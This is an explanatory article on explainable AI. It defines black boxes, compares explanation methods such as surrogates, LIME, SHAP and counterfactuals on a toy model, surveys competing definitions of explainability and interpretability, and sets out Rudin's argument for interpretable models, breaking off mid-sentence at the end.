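# Explainability and interpretability in AI: how the terms are defined and how explanation methods are compared

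## What is there to understand about an AI model, and what is an explanation of it?

Explainable AI is a field of research into how people can understand what an AI model does in general and why it gave a particular output. The field's two main terms are explainability and interpretability, and authors disagree about how they differ. The subject is older than today's AI. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could display which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. This was easy because people had written the rules. Engineers now mostly let computers derive a program's behaviour from data instead of writing rules, and people can seldom read the result.

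### Models and black boxes

A machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan applicant, and returns an output, such as a probability of default. The separate items of the input (income, age, existing debts) are its features. Engineers choose only the function's general form, which has many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure then tunes the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a neural network most parameters are weights. The input passes through layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear rule to the sum.

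Anyone who holds the network can therefore check every step of the calculation. But a single prediction can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*), too many for a person to follow from input to output. Current language models are far larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Guangming Online, 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*).

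*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complex for people to understand or if its owner keeps it proprietary. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. It takes more than 130 factors as input, and the public cannot see how it combines them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists several motives for withholding access, namely trade secrets, the privacy of other people and the worry that applicants would game a system if they knew how it worked.

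A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex to understand, and either reason can hold without the other. Three short rules that a company keeps secret are a black box to outsiders, even if the rules are easy to follow. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, but nobody can work out how the model behaves by reading them. With the strongest models, outsiders usually face both obstacles. On 1 September 2026, the top four models in a widely used capability index were closed and the next four had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Even open releases were only partly open, since none of the sixteen notable ones that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data.

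### A model small enough to read

A very small model makes it easier to see what an explanation could contain. It has four yes/no features, A1 to A4, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its output is 1 exactly when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3. The fourth feature makes no difference, so the sixteen possible inputs reduce to eight cases:

| A1 | A2 | A3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
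| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A decision tree, which is a branching series of tests, can express the same function:

- If A1 is 0, the output is 0.
- If A1 is 1, test A2.
  - If A2 is 0, test A3: the output is 1 when A3 is 0, and 0 when A3 is 1.
  - If A2 is 1, test A3: the output is 1 when A3 is 1, and 0 when A3 is 0.

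A reader needs at most three tests to get from any input to its output, and can see at once that the tree doesn't use A4. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, say that the best explanation of a model this simple is the model itself. That stops being true as trees grow. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, doubts that people can understand a large tree or rule set, and cites a user study in which the depth of the branch a reader had to follow affected comprehension most. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for, if anything, very short trees and linear models with very few terms.

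### The same function inside a neural network

Now suppose a neural network computes this function, and a person has the network but neither the table nor the tree. Training has spread the rule over a few hundred weights, none of which corresponds to "A2 equals A3". The person could still get several quite different accounts of it.

One is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presents TREPAN, an early and influential program for building one. TREPAN sends inputs to the trained network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree from them, always extending the branch where doing so could most increase the tree's agreement with the network. In the example, sixteen queries would cover every possible input, so the program could in principle recover the tree above. A real network has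 far too many possible inputs for that, so its surrogate is an approximation.

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image. It runs the model on each copy and fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The terms of that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

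SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, instead starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's feature values one at a time and measures how much the expected output changes at each step. These changes depend on the order, so a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores and the average output add up to exactly the model's output for that input. If all inputs are equally common, the example model's average output is 0.25. When every feature is 1, the output is 1, so the scores sum to 0.75, and A4's score is 0.

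A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, ideally the smallest such change. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant learns that a bank refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. Sometimes several changes are equally small. When A1 is 1, A2 is 0 and A3 is 1, the network returns 0, but changing either A2 or A3 alone would have made it return 1. Wachter and colleagues expect such ties and often prefer to offer several counterfactuals, since which of them helps depends on what the person can change. If A1 is 0 and A2 differs from A3, the smallest counterfactual requires two changes.

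The last option is to open the network and find out what its parts do. Three units are enough to compute the example. The first returns A2 − A3, or 0 if that is negative. The second returns A3 − A2, again with 0 as the floor. The third subtracts both results from A1 and also stops at 0:

output = max(0, A1 − max(0, A2 − A3) − max(0, A3 − A2))

An investigator who fed inputs to this network and watched the first unit would find it active only when A2 is 1 and A3 is 0. They could then work out that the first two units together detect a mismatch. Training rarely produces connections this orderly, and doing this kind of work on large networks is a research field of its own.

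Not everyone would call all of these explanations. Rudin describes, and objects to, the usual definition of an explanation as a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour, which fits the surrogate best. For Ribeiro and colleagues, explaining a prediction means presenting text or images that help a person see how the parts of an input relate to the output. Wachter and colleagues observe that most of the literature treats explanations as attempts to convey a model's internal logic, whereas a counterfactual describes only how the decision depended on outside facts. For comparing methods, it is more useful to define an explanation broadly, as an account of a model or of one of its outputs, and an explanation method as a procedure that produces such accounts.

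### Scope, timing and access

One way researchers classify explanations is by scope. A local explanation covers a single output, while a global one covers the model's overall behaviour. For the input just discussed, where A1 and A3 are both 1, moving A2 from 0 to 1 raises the output. If A3 is 0 instead, the same move lowers the output, and if A1 is 0 instead, it has no effect. Someone who took the local explanation as a general rule about A2 would be wrong in six of the eight cases.

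Some methods build a global account by adding up local ones, but opposite local effects can cancel out. In the example, the effect of raising A2 averages exactly zero over all cases, although A2 plainly matters. EXPLAIN and IME, two attribution methods that Robnik-Šikonja describes, avoid this by collecting the evidence for an output separately from the evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues instead pick out a small, varied set of local explanations for a person to read side by side.

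A model can be made interpretable during training or explained afterwards. A small decision tree is inherently interpretable because whoever trains it restricts the search to models that people can follow, so people need no further tool to understand it. Post-hoc methods take any finished model and produce an explanation of it.

Explanation methods also differ in the access they need to a model. Model-agnostic methods need only to send inputs and receive outputs, so they work on any model that can be queried, even if its owner keeps its internals hidden. Model-specific methods use the internals of a particular kind of model, such as the weights of a neural network. Lundberg and Lee offer both kinds of SHAP: Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, and faster versions that exploit the structure of linear models and deep networks.

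| Account of the example | Scope | Timing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the small decision tree | Global and local | Inherent | The model itself |
| Surrogate tree (TREPAN) | Global | Post-hoc | Queries only |
| LIME | Local | Post-hoc | Queries only |
| SHAP | Local | Post-hoc | Queries only, or internals for the faster versions |
| Counterfactual | Local | Post-hoc | Queries are enough in principle |
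| Inspecting units | Either | Post-hoc | Internals |

The categories overlap, as Molnar acknowledges. A linear model is a standard example of inherent interpretability. Yet people commonly explain one of its predictions by multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect. This gives the features' Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP, which is usually classed as a post-hoc method.

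### Explaining the model and explaining the world

How a model behaves and whether it is right are separate questions, but people easily confuse them because an explanation of a medical model uses medical terms and reads like a statement about patients. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko named two levels of explanation. A model-level explanation shows how a particular model makes its predictions, while a domain-level explanation would give the true causal relations in the field the model is about. Those relations are typically unknown outside artificial test problems, so explanation methods work at the model level. Robnik-Šikonja adds that an explanation can be correct even when the prediction is wrong, although in practice more accurate models have tended to yield better explanations.

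Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, the LIME explanation highlighted the snow. This correctly explained the classifier's prediction, even though snow has nothing to do with what makes an animal a wolf. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning trusted the classifier. Afterwards, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

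The researchers had built that fault in on purpose. Another of their classifiers, which sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, picked up a fault from its data. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed it relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on ordinary web pages about the same two subjects.

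The example model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that A4 always equaled A3 in the training data. One network might then learn to compare A2 with A3 and another to compare A2 with A4, and no test on that data could tell them apart. A faithful explanation of the second network would give weight to A4 and none to A3. It would be true of that network but would mislead anyone who took it for a finding about the world. Molnar discusses the general problem as the Rashomon effect, named after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one killing. Several models predict about equally well, but their explanations differ, and it is unclear which to interpret.

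Craven and Shavlik measured the two levels separately. On a set of heart-disease records, TREPAN's tree matched the network's answer in 94.1% of the test cases. The tree was correct in 81.8% of them and the network in 84.5%, so even a perfect copy of the network would have been wrong about roughly one patient in six. A loan counterfactual has the same limit. It can be true that the bank's model would have approved the applicant at an income of £45,000, but this doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

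Two questions remain. The first is what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean, since one author uses a word for the readable tree and another uses it for the scores and counterfactuals produced afterwards. The second is which properties a person can use to distinguish explanation methods and choose between them, when a surrogate, a list of attributions and a counterfactual all describe the same network.

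## How do researchers distinguish explainability from interpretability?

Researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" in at least five ways. Some treat the words as synonyms. Others distinguish them, but by different criteria: whether people can follow a model unaided, how accurate an account of the model is, whether the account covers a general concept or a single decision, or whether an audience comes to understand it. A 2026 review for physicists adds another version, in which explaining a model means connecting it to existing scientific knowledge.

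### Synonyms, or a passive and an active property

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses one definition for both explainability and interpretability, taken from Biran and Cotton: "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller distinguishes this property from explanation, the act of telling someone why a system decided as it did. Explanation is one way to help an observer understand a decision, but a system could also make decisions that are easy to understand in the first place. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good, whether or not the decision was based on them. For example, a bank could justify refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's debts even if its model never used them.

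Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object to the "interchangeable misuse" of the two words. In their survey of about 400 works, interpretability is a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is an active characteristic and covers any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. They separate the two because interpretability comes from a model's design, whereas people can explain a model whose design they cannot follow. In their view, post-hoc methods can make an uninterpretable model explainable. Rudin draws a similar distinction but uses it to argue against relying on explained black boxes.

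The active half of the definition fits LIME and SHAP awkwardly, because an analyst runs these programs on a model, and the model only returns outputs for the inputs it receives. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also define interpretability as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in terms a human can understand, which sounds no more passive than explainability. Their fuller account of explainability is clearer. It treats an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker, and requires that interface to be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people.

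The two surveys use different terms, but both distinguish how well people can understand a system from what someone does to help them understand it. Miller calls this help "explanation", while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include it under "explainability".

### Accuracy as well as clarity

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) use a stricter definition of explainability, which requires a model's explanations to be both interpretable and complete. An explanation is interpretable if it describes a system's internals simply enough, and in familiar enough vocabulary, for a person to understand. It is complete to the extent that it describes the system's operation accurately, and a more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They therefore hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that interpretable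 models are not always explainable.

It is easy to make an explanation either complete or understandable if it doesn't have to be both. For example, a list of every parameter and operation in a neural network is a complete explanation, but nobody could follow it.

SHAP scores for the small four-feature model, which returns 1 when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, have the opposite fault. If all four features are 1, A1 scores 0.33, while A2 and A3 score 0.21 each. Changing both A2 and A3 to 0 would leave the output at 1, because they would still be equal, but a reader might expect the output to fall because their scores make up more than half of the total.

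Gilpin and colleagues worry that a simplified description can persuade people without informing them. They cite Herman's warning that human ratings favour simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on them may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. They recommend that systems offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and that researchers judge a method across the whole range from the simplest description to the most complete.

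Much of the research that Miller reviews supports giving short explanations. People rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes and want to know why one thing happened instead of another. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs. This is compatible with the position of Gilpin and colleagues, since a short answer can be true and be backed by a fuller one.

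Miller goes further, writing that if an explanation is meant to win trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving its true cause. Gilpin and colleagues would reject that, and they would still disagree with Miller even if they all used the same terms.

Their own definition also has gaps. Completeness is a matter of degree, and they do not say how complete a model must be to count as explainable. They also describe explainable models as able to summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust "or" produce insights into causes. Read literally, the "or" would include models that only gain users' trust, which they want to exclude.

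### Concepts and single decisions

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define "interpretation" and "explanation" rather than "interpretability" and "explainability". An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a class that a network predicts, into a domain that people can make sense of. Images and text are such domains, but lists of undocumented features and the vectors that networks use to represent words are not. An explanation is the set of features in an understandable domain that contributed to the decision on one example.

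Suppose a network recognises boats. The unit in its last layer that stands for "boat" holds only a number, and nobody can look at a number and see a boat. Montavon and colleagues interpret such a unit by activation maximisation, a search for the input *x* that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

log p(boat | *x*) − λ‖*x*‖²

The term on the left is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to "boat". The term on the right penalises inputs that lie far from zero, and λ sets how heavily. The search produces a prototype, an image that the network classifies as a boat with high confidence. Interpretation in this sense is usually global, whereas explanation is local and concerns the decision about one particular photograph. Its result is a heatmap marking the pixels that most strongly supported "boat".

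The prototype also depends on the search method. With the simple penalty above, prototypes for photographs are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour. Montavon and colleagues got sharper ones by adding a second model trained to model real data. In their test on handwritten digits, the network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only those made with a second model looked realistic. They warn that a second model that fits its data too closely can hide the network's failures, because the prototypes then reflect the data instead of the network.

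Their definition of explanation excludes sensitivity analysis, which people often present as an explanation. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the square of the rate at which the output changes with that pixel. For a car detector, these scores show what would make the picture more or less like a car, but they don't identify the features that led the detector to classify it as a car.

Both definitions apply to post-hoc analysis of a trained network. Montavon and colleagues limit themselves to a functional understanding, which means describing how the network behaves without trying to work out what happens inside it.

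### Understanding in a particular audience

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". They describe it as a process in which the person giving or receiving the explanation uses background knowledge to reason about transparent information from a model. Transparency alone is not enough. For example, anyone can watch an object fall off a table, but how well they understand the fall depends on how much physics they know.

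Decision trees illustrate the difference. A drawing of a small tree is both transparent and explainable to a reader who knows how to follow the branches and what the features mean. A drawing of a very large tree is just as transparent, but most readers cannot reason about it. An algorithm can do some of the reasoning for them, for example by finding a neighbouring branch that leads to a different output and reporting which test separates the two.

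People can misread even small trees. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training assumed that the feature at the top of a tree was the most important. The four-feature model shows why this is a mistake. Its tree tests A1 first, but a slightly larger tree could test A2 first and give the same output for every input.

Because this definition depends on understanding, researchers have to test people as well as software. Sokol and Flach compare this to education, where teachers question pupils to find out what they have understood. Someone who has memorised a textbook may pass an exam and still fail to solve a related problem, so the test should include cases the explanation didn't cover.

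Zhong (2026), in *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations), also defines the terms in relation to people, but distinguishes the person who interprets from the person who explains. The framework borrows two terms from knowledge management research. Sense-reading is interpreting the information one receives, and sense-giving is conveying meaning to someone else. Interpretability is then how well someone can make sense of what they observe, whether that is an event, a model, an account or some other representation. Explainability is the ability to construct an account of an event or outcome and communicate it to help someone understand it.

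Zhong uses "explain" and "interpret" to describe roles that people play, not to sort AI systems into two kinds. For example, a bank analyst might study a model's SHAP scores and then write to an applicant about a refused loan. The analyst interprets the scores and explains the refusal, and the applicant interprets the letter. The framework defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations, so a project can do well on one and badly on another. The applicant may find the letter baffling even though the analyst understood the model perfectly.

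Under Zhong's definition, the analyst has still explained the refusal even if the letter baffles its recipient, because the letter was intended to make the refusal understandable. Whether recipients do understand it is a separate question, which researchers would answer by studying them. Sokol and Flach make understanding part of the definition, so for them a baffling letter does not provide explainability.

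### Connecting a model to existing knowledge

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. They use "explainability" for the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge in the relevant field.

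Some researchers want to ask the same questions about interpretability and explainability of both machine-learned models and traditional physics, which they think differ only in size. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because its form stays the same. Astronomers use simple formulas with a few adjustable parameters to describe how density varies within a halo of dark matter. These formulas are also interpretable, since anyone can see how each parameter changes the curve, but nobody can explain from physical principles why the curve has that shape.

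Gambhir and colleagues add that a model generally can't be explainable without being interpretable, because a person must identify some part or behaviour of the model before relating it to anything known, though this interpretation can be quite partial. They count lattice gauge theory, a method for simulating the forces inside atomic nuclei, as highly explainable because it implements established theory, no matter how complex the computation is.

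Two earlier papers on AI use the words almost the other way round. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) define explainability as providing insights to a target audience to meet a need. They define interpretability as the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about its field. For the physicists, a link to domain knowledge makes a model explainable, but for Saeed and Omlin it makes an explanation interpretable.

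In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) treat interpretation as a step that follows explanation. Explaining means describing facts about a model in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts, and interpreting means assigning meaning to that description. For example, computing which pixels most affect a network's output is part of an explanation, while concluding from them that the network recognises a chicken by its beak is an interpretation.

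### The definitions applied to three systems

Three systems illustrate the differences. The first is the short decision tree for the four-feature model. The second is a neural network that computes the same function and comes with SHAP scores. The third is a language model (a program that generates text) that reads a loan application, recommends refusal and writes a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons are also generated text, and their fluency is no evidence that they describe how the model reached its recommendation.

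| Definition | Short decision tree | Network with SHAP scores | Language model that states its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Interpretable, which means the same as explainable | Partly, since the scores show which features counted but not how they combined | Only if the stated reasons were the cause; otherwise they are at best a justification |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretable by design | Not interpretable, but explainable if the scores are an accurate proxy | Not interpretable, but explainable if the reasons are an accurate proxy |
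| Gilpin and colleagues | Explainable, because the tree is both simple and complete | The scores are interpretable but incomplete | The reasons are easy to read, but their completeness is unknown |
| Montavon and colleagues | The features tested on the way to an output explain it | The scores are an explanation; a prototype would be an interpretation | An explanation only if the reasons pick out inputs that contributed |
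| Sokol and Flach | Explainable to people who can read a tree and know the features | Explainable to people who can reason from the scores to an understanding | Explainable to people who come to understand the model, not merely to believe it |
| Zhong | An interpretable model, but someone still has to communicate the result | The analyst interprets the scores and explains the output to a recipient | Unresolved if nobody can trace the reasons to evidence |
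| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretable; explainable once someone connects A1 to A4 with knowledge of a field | Partly interpretable; explainable if the scores fit such knowledge | Neither, if the model is proprietary |

Some of these verdicts come from the papers themselves, and the others follow from applying the definitions. Sokol and Flach discuss small trees, and Zhong leaves open how to classify untraceable rationales. Gambhir and colleagues place common proprietary language models in neither category because users have no access to them.

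Nearly everyone accepts the small tree. Most verdicts on the language model depend on whether its stated reasons are accurate, which researchers can determine only by experiment. The network with SHAP scores causes the most confusion. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call it explainable but not interpretable, while Gilpin and colleagues would call the scores interpretable but would not yet call the network explainable.

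### Disagreements about words and about explanations

One way to test such a clash is to replace each disputed word with its definition, and here doing so leaves no disagreement. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mean that people cannot follow the network unaided, while Gilpin and colleagues mean that people can easily read the scores, and both are true. The two groups also want much the same thing from an explanation, since an accurate proxy that people can comprehend is close to an account that is both complete and interpretable.

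The physicists' dispute with Palacio and colleagues is also about terminology. Gambhir and colleagues say that interpretation comes before explanation, and Palacio and colleagues say the opposite. Both describe someone who first extracts information about a model and then connects it with what people know about the task, but they swap the names of the two steps.

Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, reverse another common usage. They define interpretability as understanding from outside a model how its inputs relate to its outputs, and explainability as looking inside the model to understand how it produced an output. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for inner workings, as does the field of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Habiba and colleagues present their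 version as a synthesis of earlier definitions, but some entries in their table of those definitions conflict with it. Under interpretability, the table lists the question "how does the model work?" and quotes Gilpin and colleagues on describing a system's internals.

Other definitions differ only in emphasis. Montavon and colleagues count a heatmap of one photograph as an explanation regardless of who looks at it, while Sokol and Flach would ask whether a given viewer learns anything from it. A researcher can consider both criteria without contradiction.

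Some disagreements remain after the substitution, including whether an explanation may sacrifice truth to win trust and who can receive an explanation. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, expect AI systems to ask one another for explanations, for instance when they negotiate over shared goals. Palacio and colleagues reserve the word for human recipients and say that a machine using the same output is carrying out verification. This disagreement affects what researchers measure, because an explanation meant for a machine doesn't need to be tested for human understanding.

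Researchers also disagree about whether a transparent model explains itself. Zhong describes one group for whom interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability and transparent models can explain their outputs by default, and presents Gilpin and colleagues as holding the reverse. But Gilpin and colleagues also hold that an explainable model must be interpretable; they deny that interpretability is sufficient for explainability.

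Čyras and colleagues, who work on systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules, regard some modern techniques of this kind as effectively interpretable even though their workings are difficult to explain. In answer set programming, for example, people state a problem as logical rules and a solver searches for solutions. Every rule may be readable, yet it can still be hard to explain why the solver returned one answer and not another.

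### How people use the words in practice

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, held 15 interviews between December 2023 and September 2024, asking people who work with language-processing systems what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean to them. Seven interviewees said the terms were interchangeable. Ten associated explainability with a model's outputs and decisions, and ten associated interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its internals.

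The groups of seven and ten must overlap, since there were only 15 people, so at least two called the words interchangeable and still linked explainability with outputs in particular. Evidently, someone can see a difference between two words without thinking it worth insisting on. The interviewers may also have encouraged people to find a difference, since they sent the questions in advance and asked people to define the terms and differentiate between them.

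The sample is small and selective. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 were interested in taking part, and found one more through a referral. All the interviews were in English. They report that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than academic researchers, but they interviewed only five or six academics. The list of participants shows ten people from industry and five from universities, while the discussion of limitations mentions nine and six. They caution against generalising from their percentages. The study shows that both habits exist among people who do this work, but not how common either is across AI.

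Surveys are just as divided. Saeed and Omlin examined 58 works, most of them surveys, and list 23 that call for more formal rigour, which includes agreed definitions as well as better measurement. Sokol and Flach found at least 17 terms in use for explainability and related concepts, among them "intelligibility", "transparency" and "simulatability". Authors often use these terms interchangeably without defining them.

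Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that researchers do not all agree on exact definitions but that the rough meanings are not in dispute. They associate interpretability with a visible link between inputs and outputs or an obvious mechanism, and explainability with explicit descriptions such as rules or answers to questions. They use the words interchangeably for the rest of their survey. Dhaini and colleagues use only "explainability" in the rest of their paper. Even the rough meanings are less settled than Mumuni and Mumuni suggest, since Habiba and colleagues assign a model's inner workings to explainability, while ten of the 15 interviewees assigned them to interpretability.

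### Could any of the definitions be correct?

A definition can stipulate how an author will use a word, or it can report how people already use it, in which case it can be true or false. Usage varies so much that no single report could be true of AI research as a whole, although one might be true of a smaller community. For example, the interviews offer some support for the claim that people who work on language processing tend to associate explainability with outputs and interpretability with internals. When Barredo Arrieta and colleagues speak of "misuse", they imply that the field has a correct usage, which the evidence doesn't support.

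Most of the other authors stipulate their definitions, some of them openly. Montavon and colleagues define the terms as their tutorial uses them. Čyras and colleagues write that they "stipulate" what an explainable system has to produce, and Zhong offers working definitions. Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions match common usage in AI, but leave open whether the definitions are good.

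Under the physicists' definitions, an explainable model must be at least partly interpretable, because explaining means doing something further with an interpretation. Under the definitions of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, a model can easily be explainable without being interpretable. Each statement follows from a choice of definitions, though it can look like a discovery. Such definitions cannot be false, so no experiment could decide between the two statements. Experiments can, however, test whether drawings of decision trees mislead untrained readers, or whether people who see SHAP scores predict a model's behaviour better than people who don't.

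Some stipulated definitions suit a purpose better than others, and circular ones are of little use. Sokol and Flach give the example "something is explainable when we can interpret it", which is uninformative unless "interpret" is also defined. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' second definition of interpretability, as an ability to explain, has a similar weakness.

A definition is more useful if it leads researchers to do something they might otherwise neglect. Using Gilpin and colleagues' description of completeness, they can measure how many situations an explanation lets a person predict the model's behavior in. Under Sokol and Flach's definition, they need to test explanations on their intended audience, and under Zhong's, they need to record where each claim in an explanation came from. Each definition also has a drawback. For example, one that depends on the audience cannot give a model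 a single permanent label, because the same decision tree may be explainable to an engineer but not to a loan applicant.

The choice of definition matters when a requirement uses one of these words. Suppose a bank's contract for a credit model says only that the model must be explainable. A supplier who follows Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could deliver a neural network with SHAP scores, if the scores were accurate and the staff could understand them. Gilpin and colleagues would expect an account that let the staff predict the model's behaviour more widely, and Habiba and colleagues would expect an account of its inner workings. The bank could avoid the dispute by replacing the word with what it needs, for instance that a loan officer must be able to predict how a change in an applicant's income would affect the result.

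## Is an interpretable model better than an explained black box?

A bank that has specified what it needs from a credit model must still choose between a model its staff can read and a more complex one that comes with explanations. Rudin argues that organisations should choose the readable model for high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail, loans and medical treatment. Rudin's two main reasons are that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that a simple model is often about as accurate. Experiments support the claim about accuracy well for data in tables, such as loan or patient records, but much less for images and text.

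### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a second model that approximates the black box. If the surrogate matched the black box on every input, it would be the same function in readable form, and people could use it and discard the original. If they can't replace the black box this way, the surrogate must be wrong on some inputs. When a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader who can't tell which ones has reason to doubt them all.

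A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has studied, both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A judge or defendant who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

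Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed the court tool COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race may help predict the scores only because a linear model cannot fit the nonlinear pattern. This leaves open whether COMPAS is fair, since a model can burden one racial group more heavily without using race as an input.

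Other explanations are true but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The heatmaps show which pixels matter but not what the network does with them.

Black boxes also cause practical problems. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and some may not know they need to. The tool also requires 130 or more entries. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

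### How accurate simple models can be

These objections would count for less if readable models made far more mistakes. Rudin answers with a model for predicting arrests within two years, which a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
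- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, these rules produce false alarms and missed arrests at rates similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts could do without a secret tool, but not that short rules can match a complex model learned from data.

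A 2018 competition on credit data from the scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. An interpretable model did just as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found and corrected problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

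Rudin explains such results by the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict about equally well, making a readable one easier to find. The Rashomon set is the collection of models whose error is close to that of the best model, for example within one percentage point. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a model from a simpler class is about as accurate as the best model in a more complex one.

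Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that identical inputs can have different outcomes. For example, two loan applicants with the same record may differ in whether they repay. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so a flexible model easily fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new cases. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to a smaller class of simpler models. A larger share of the models in that class performs close to the best, so an even simpler one is likely to be among them.

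Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, cites an early example from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO. Hoadley reported in 2001 that models using from 27 to 36 applicant characteristics did equally well on test data. His additive scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

A simple, accurate model may exist and still be hard to find. For rule lists and decision trees, Rudin states the task as choosing the model *f* that makes this sum as small as possible:

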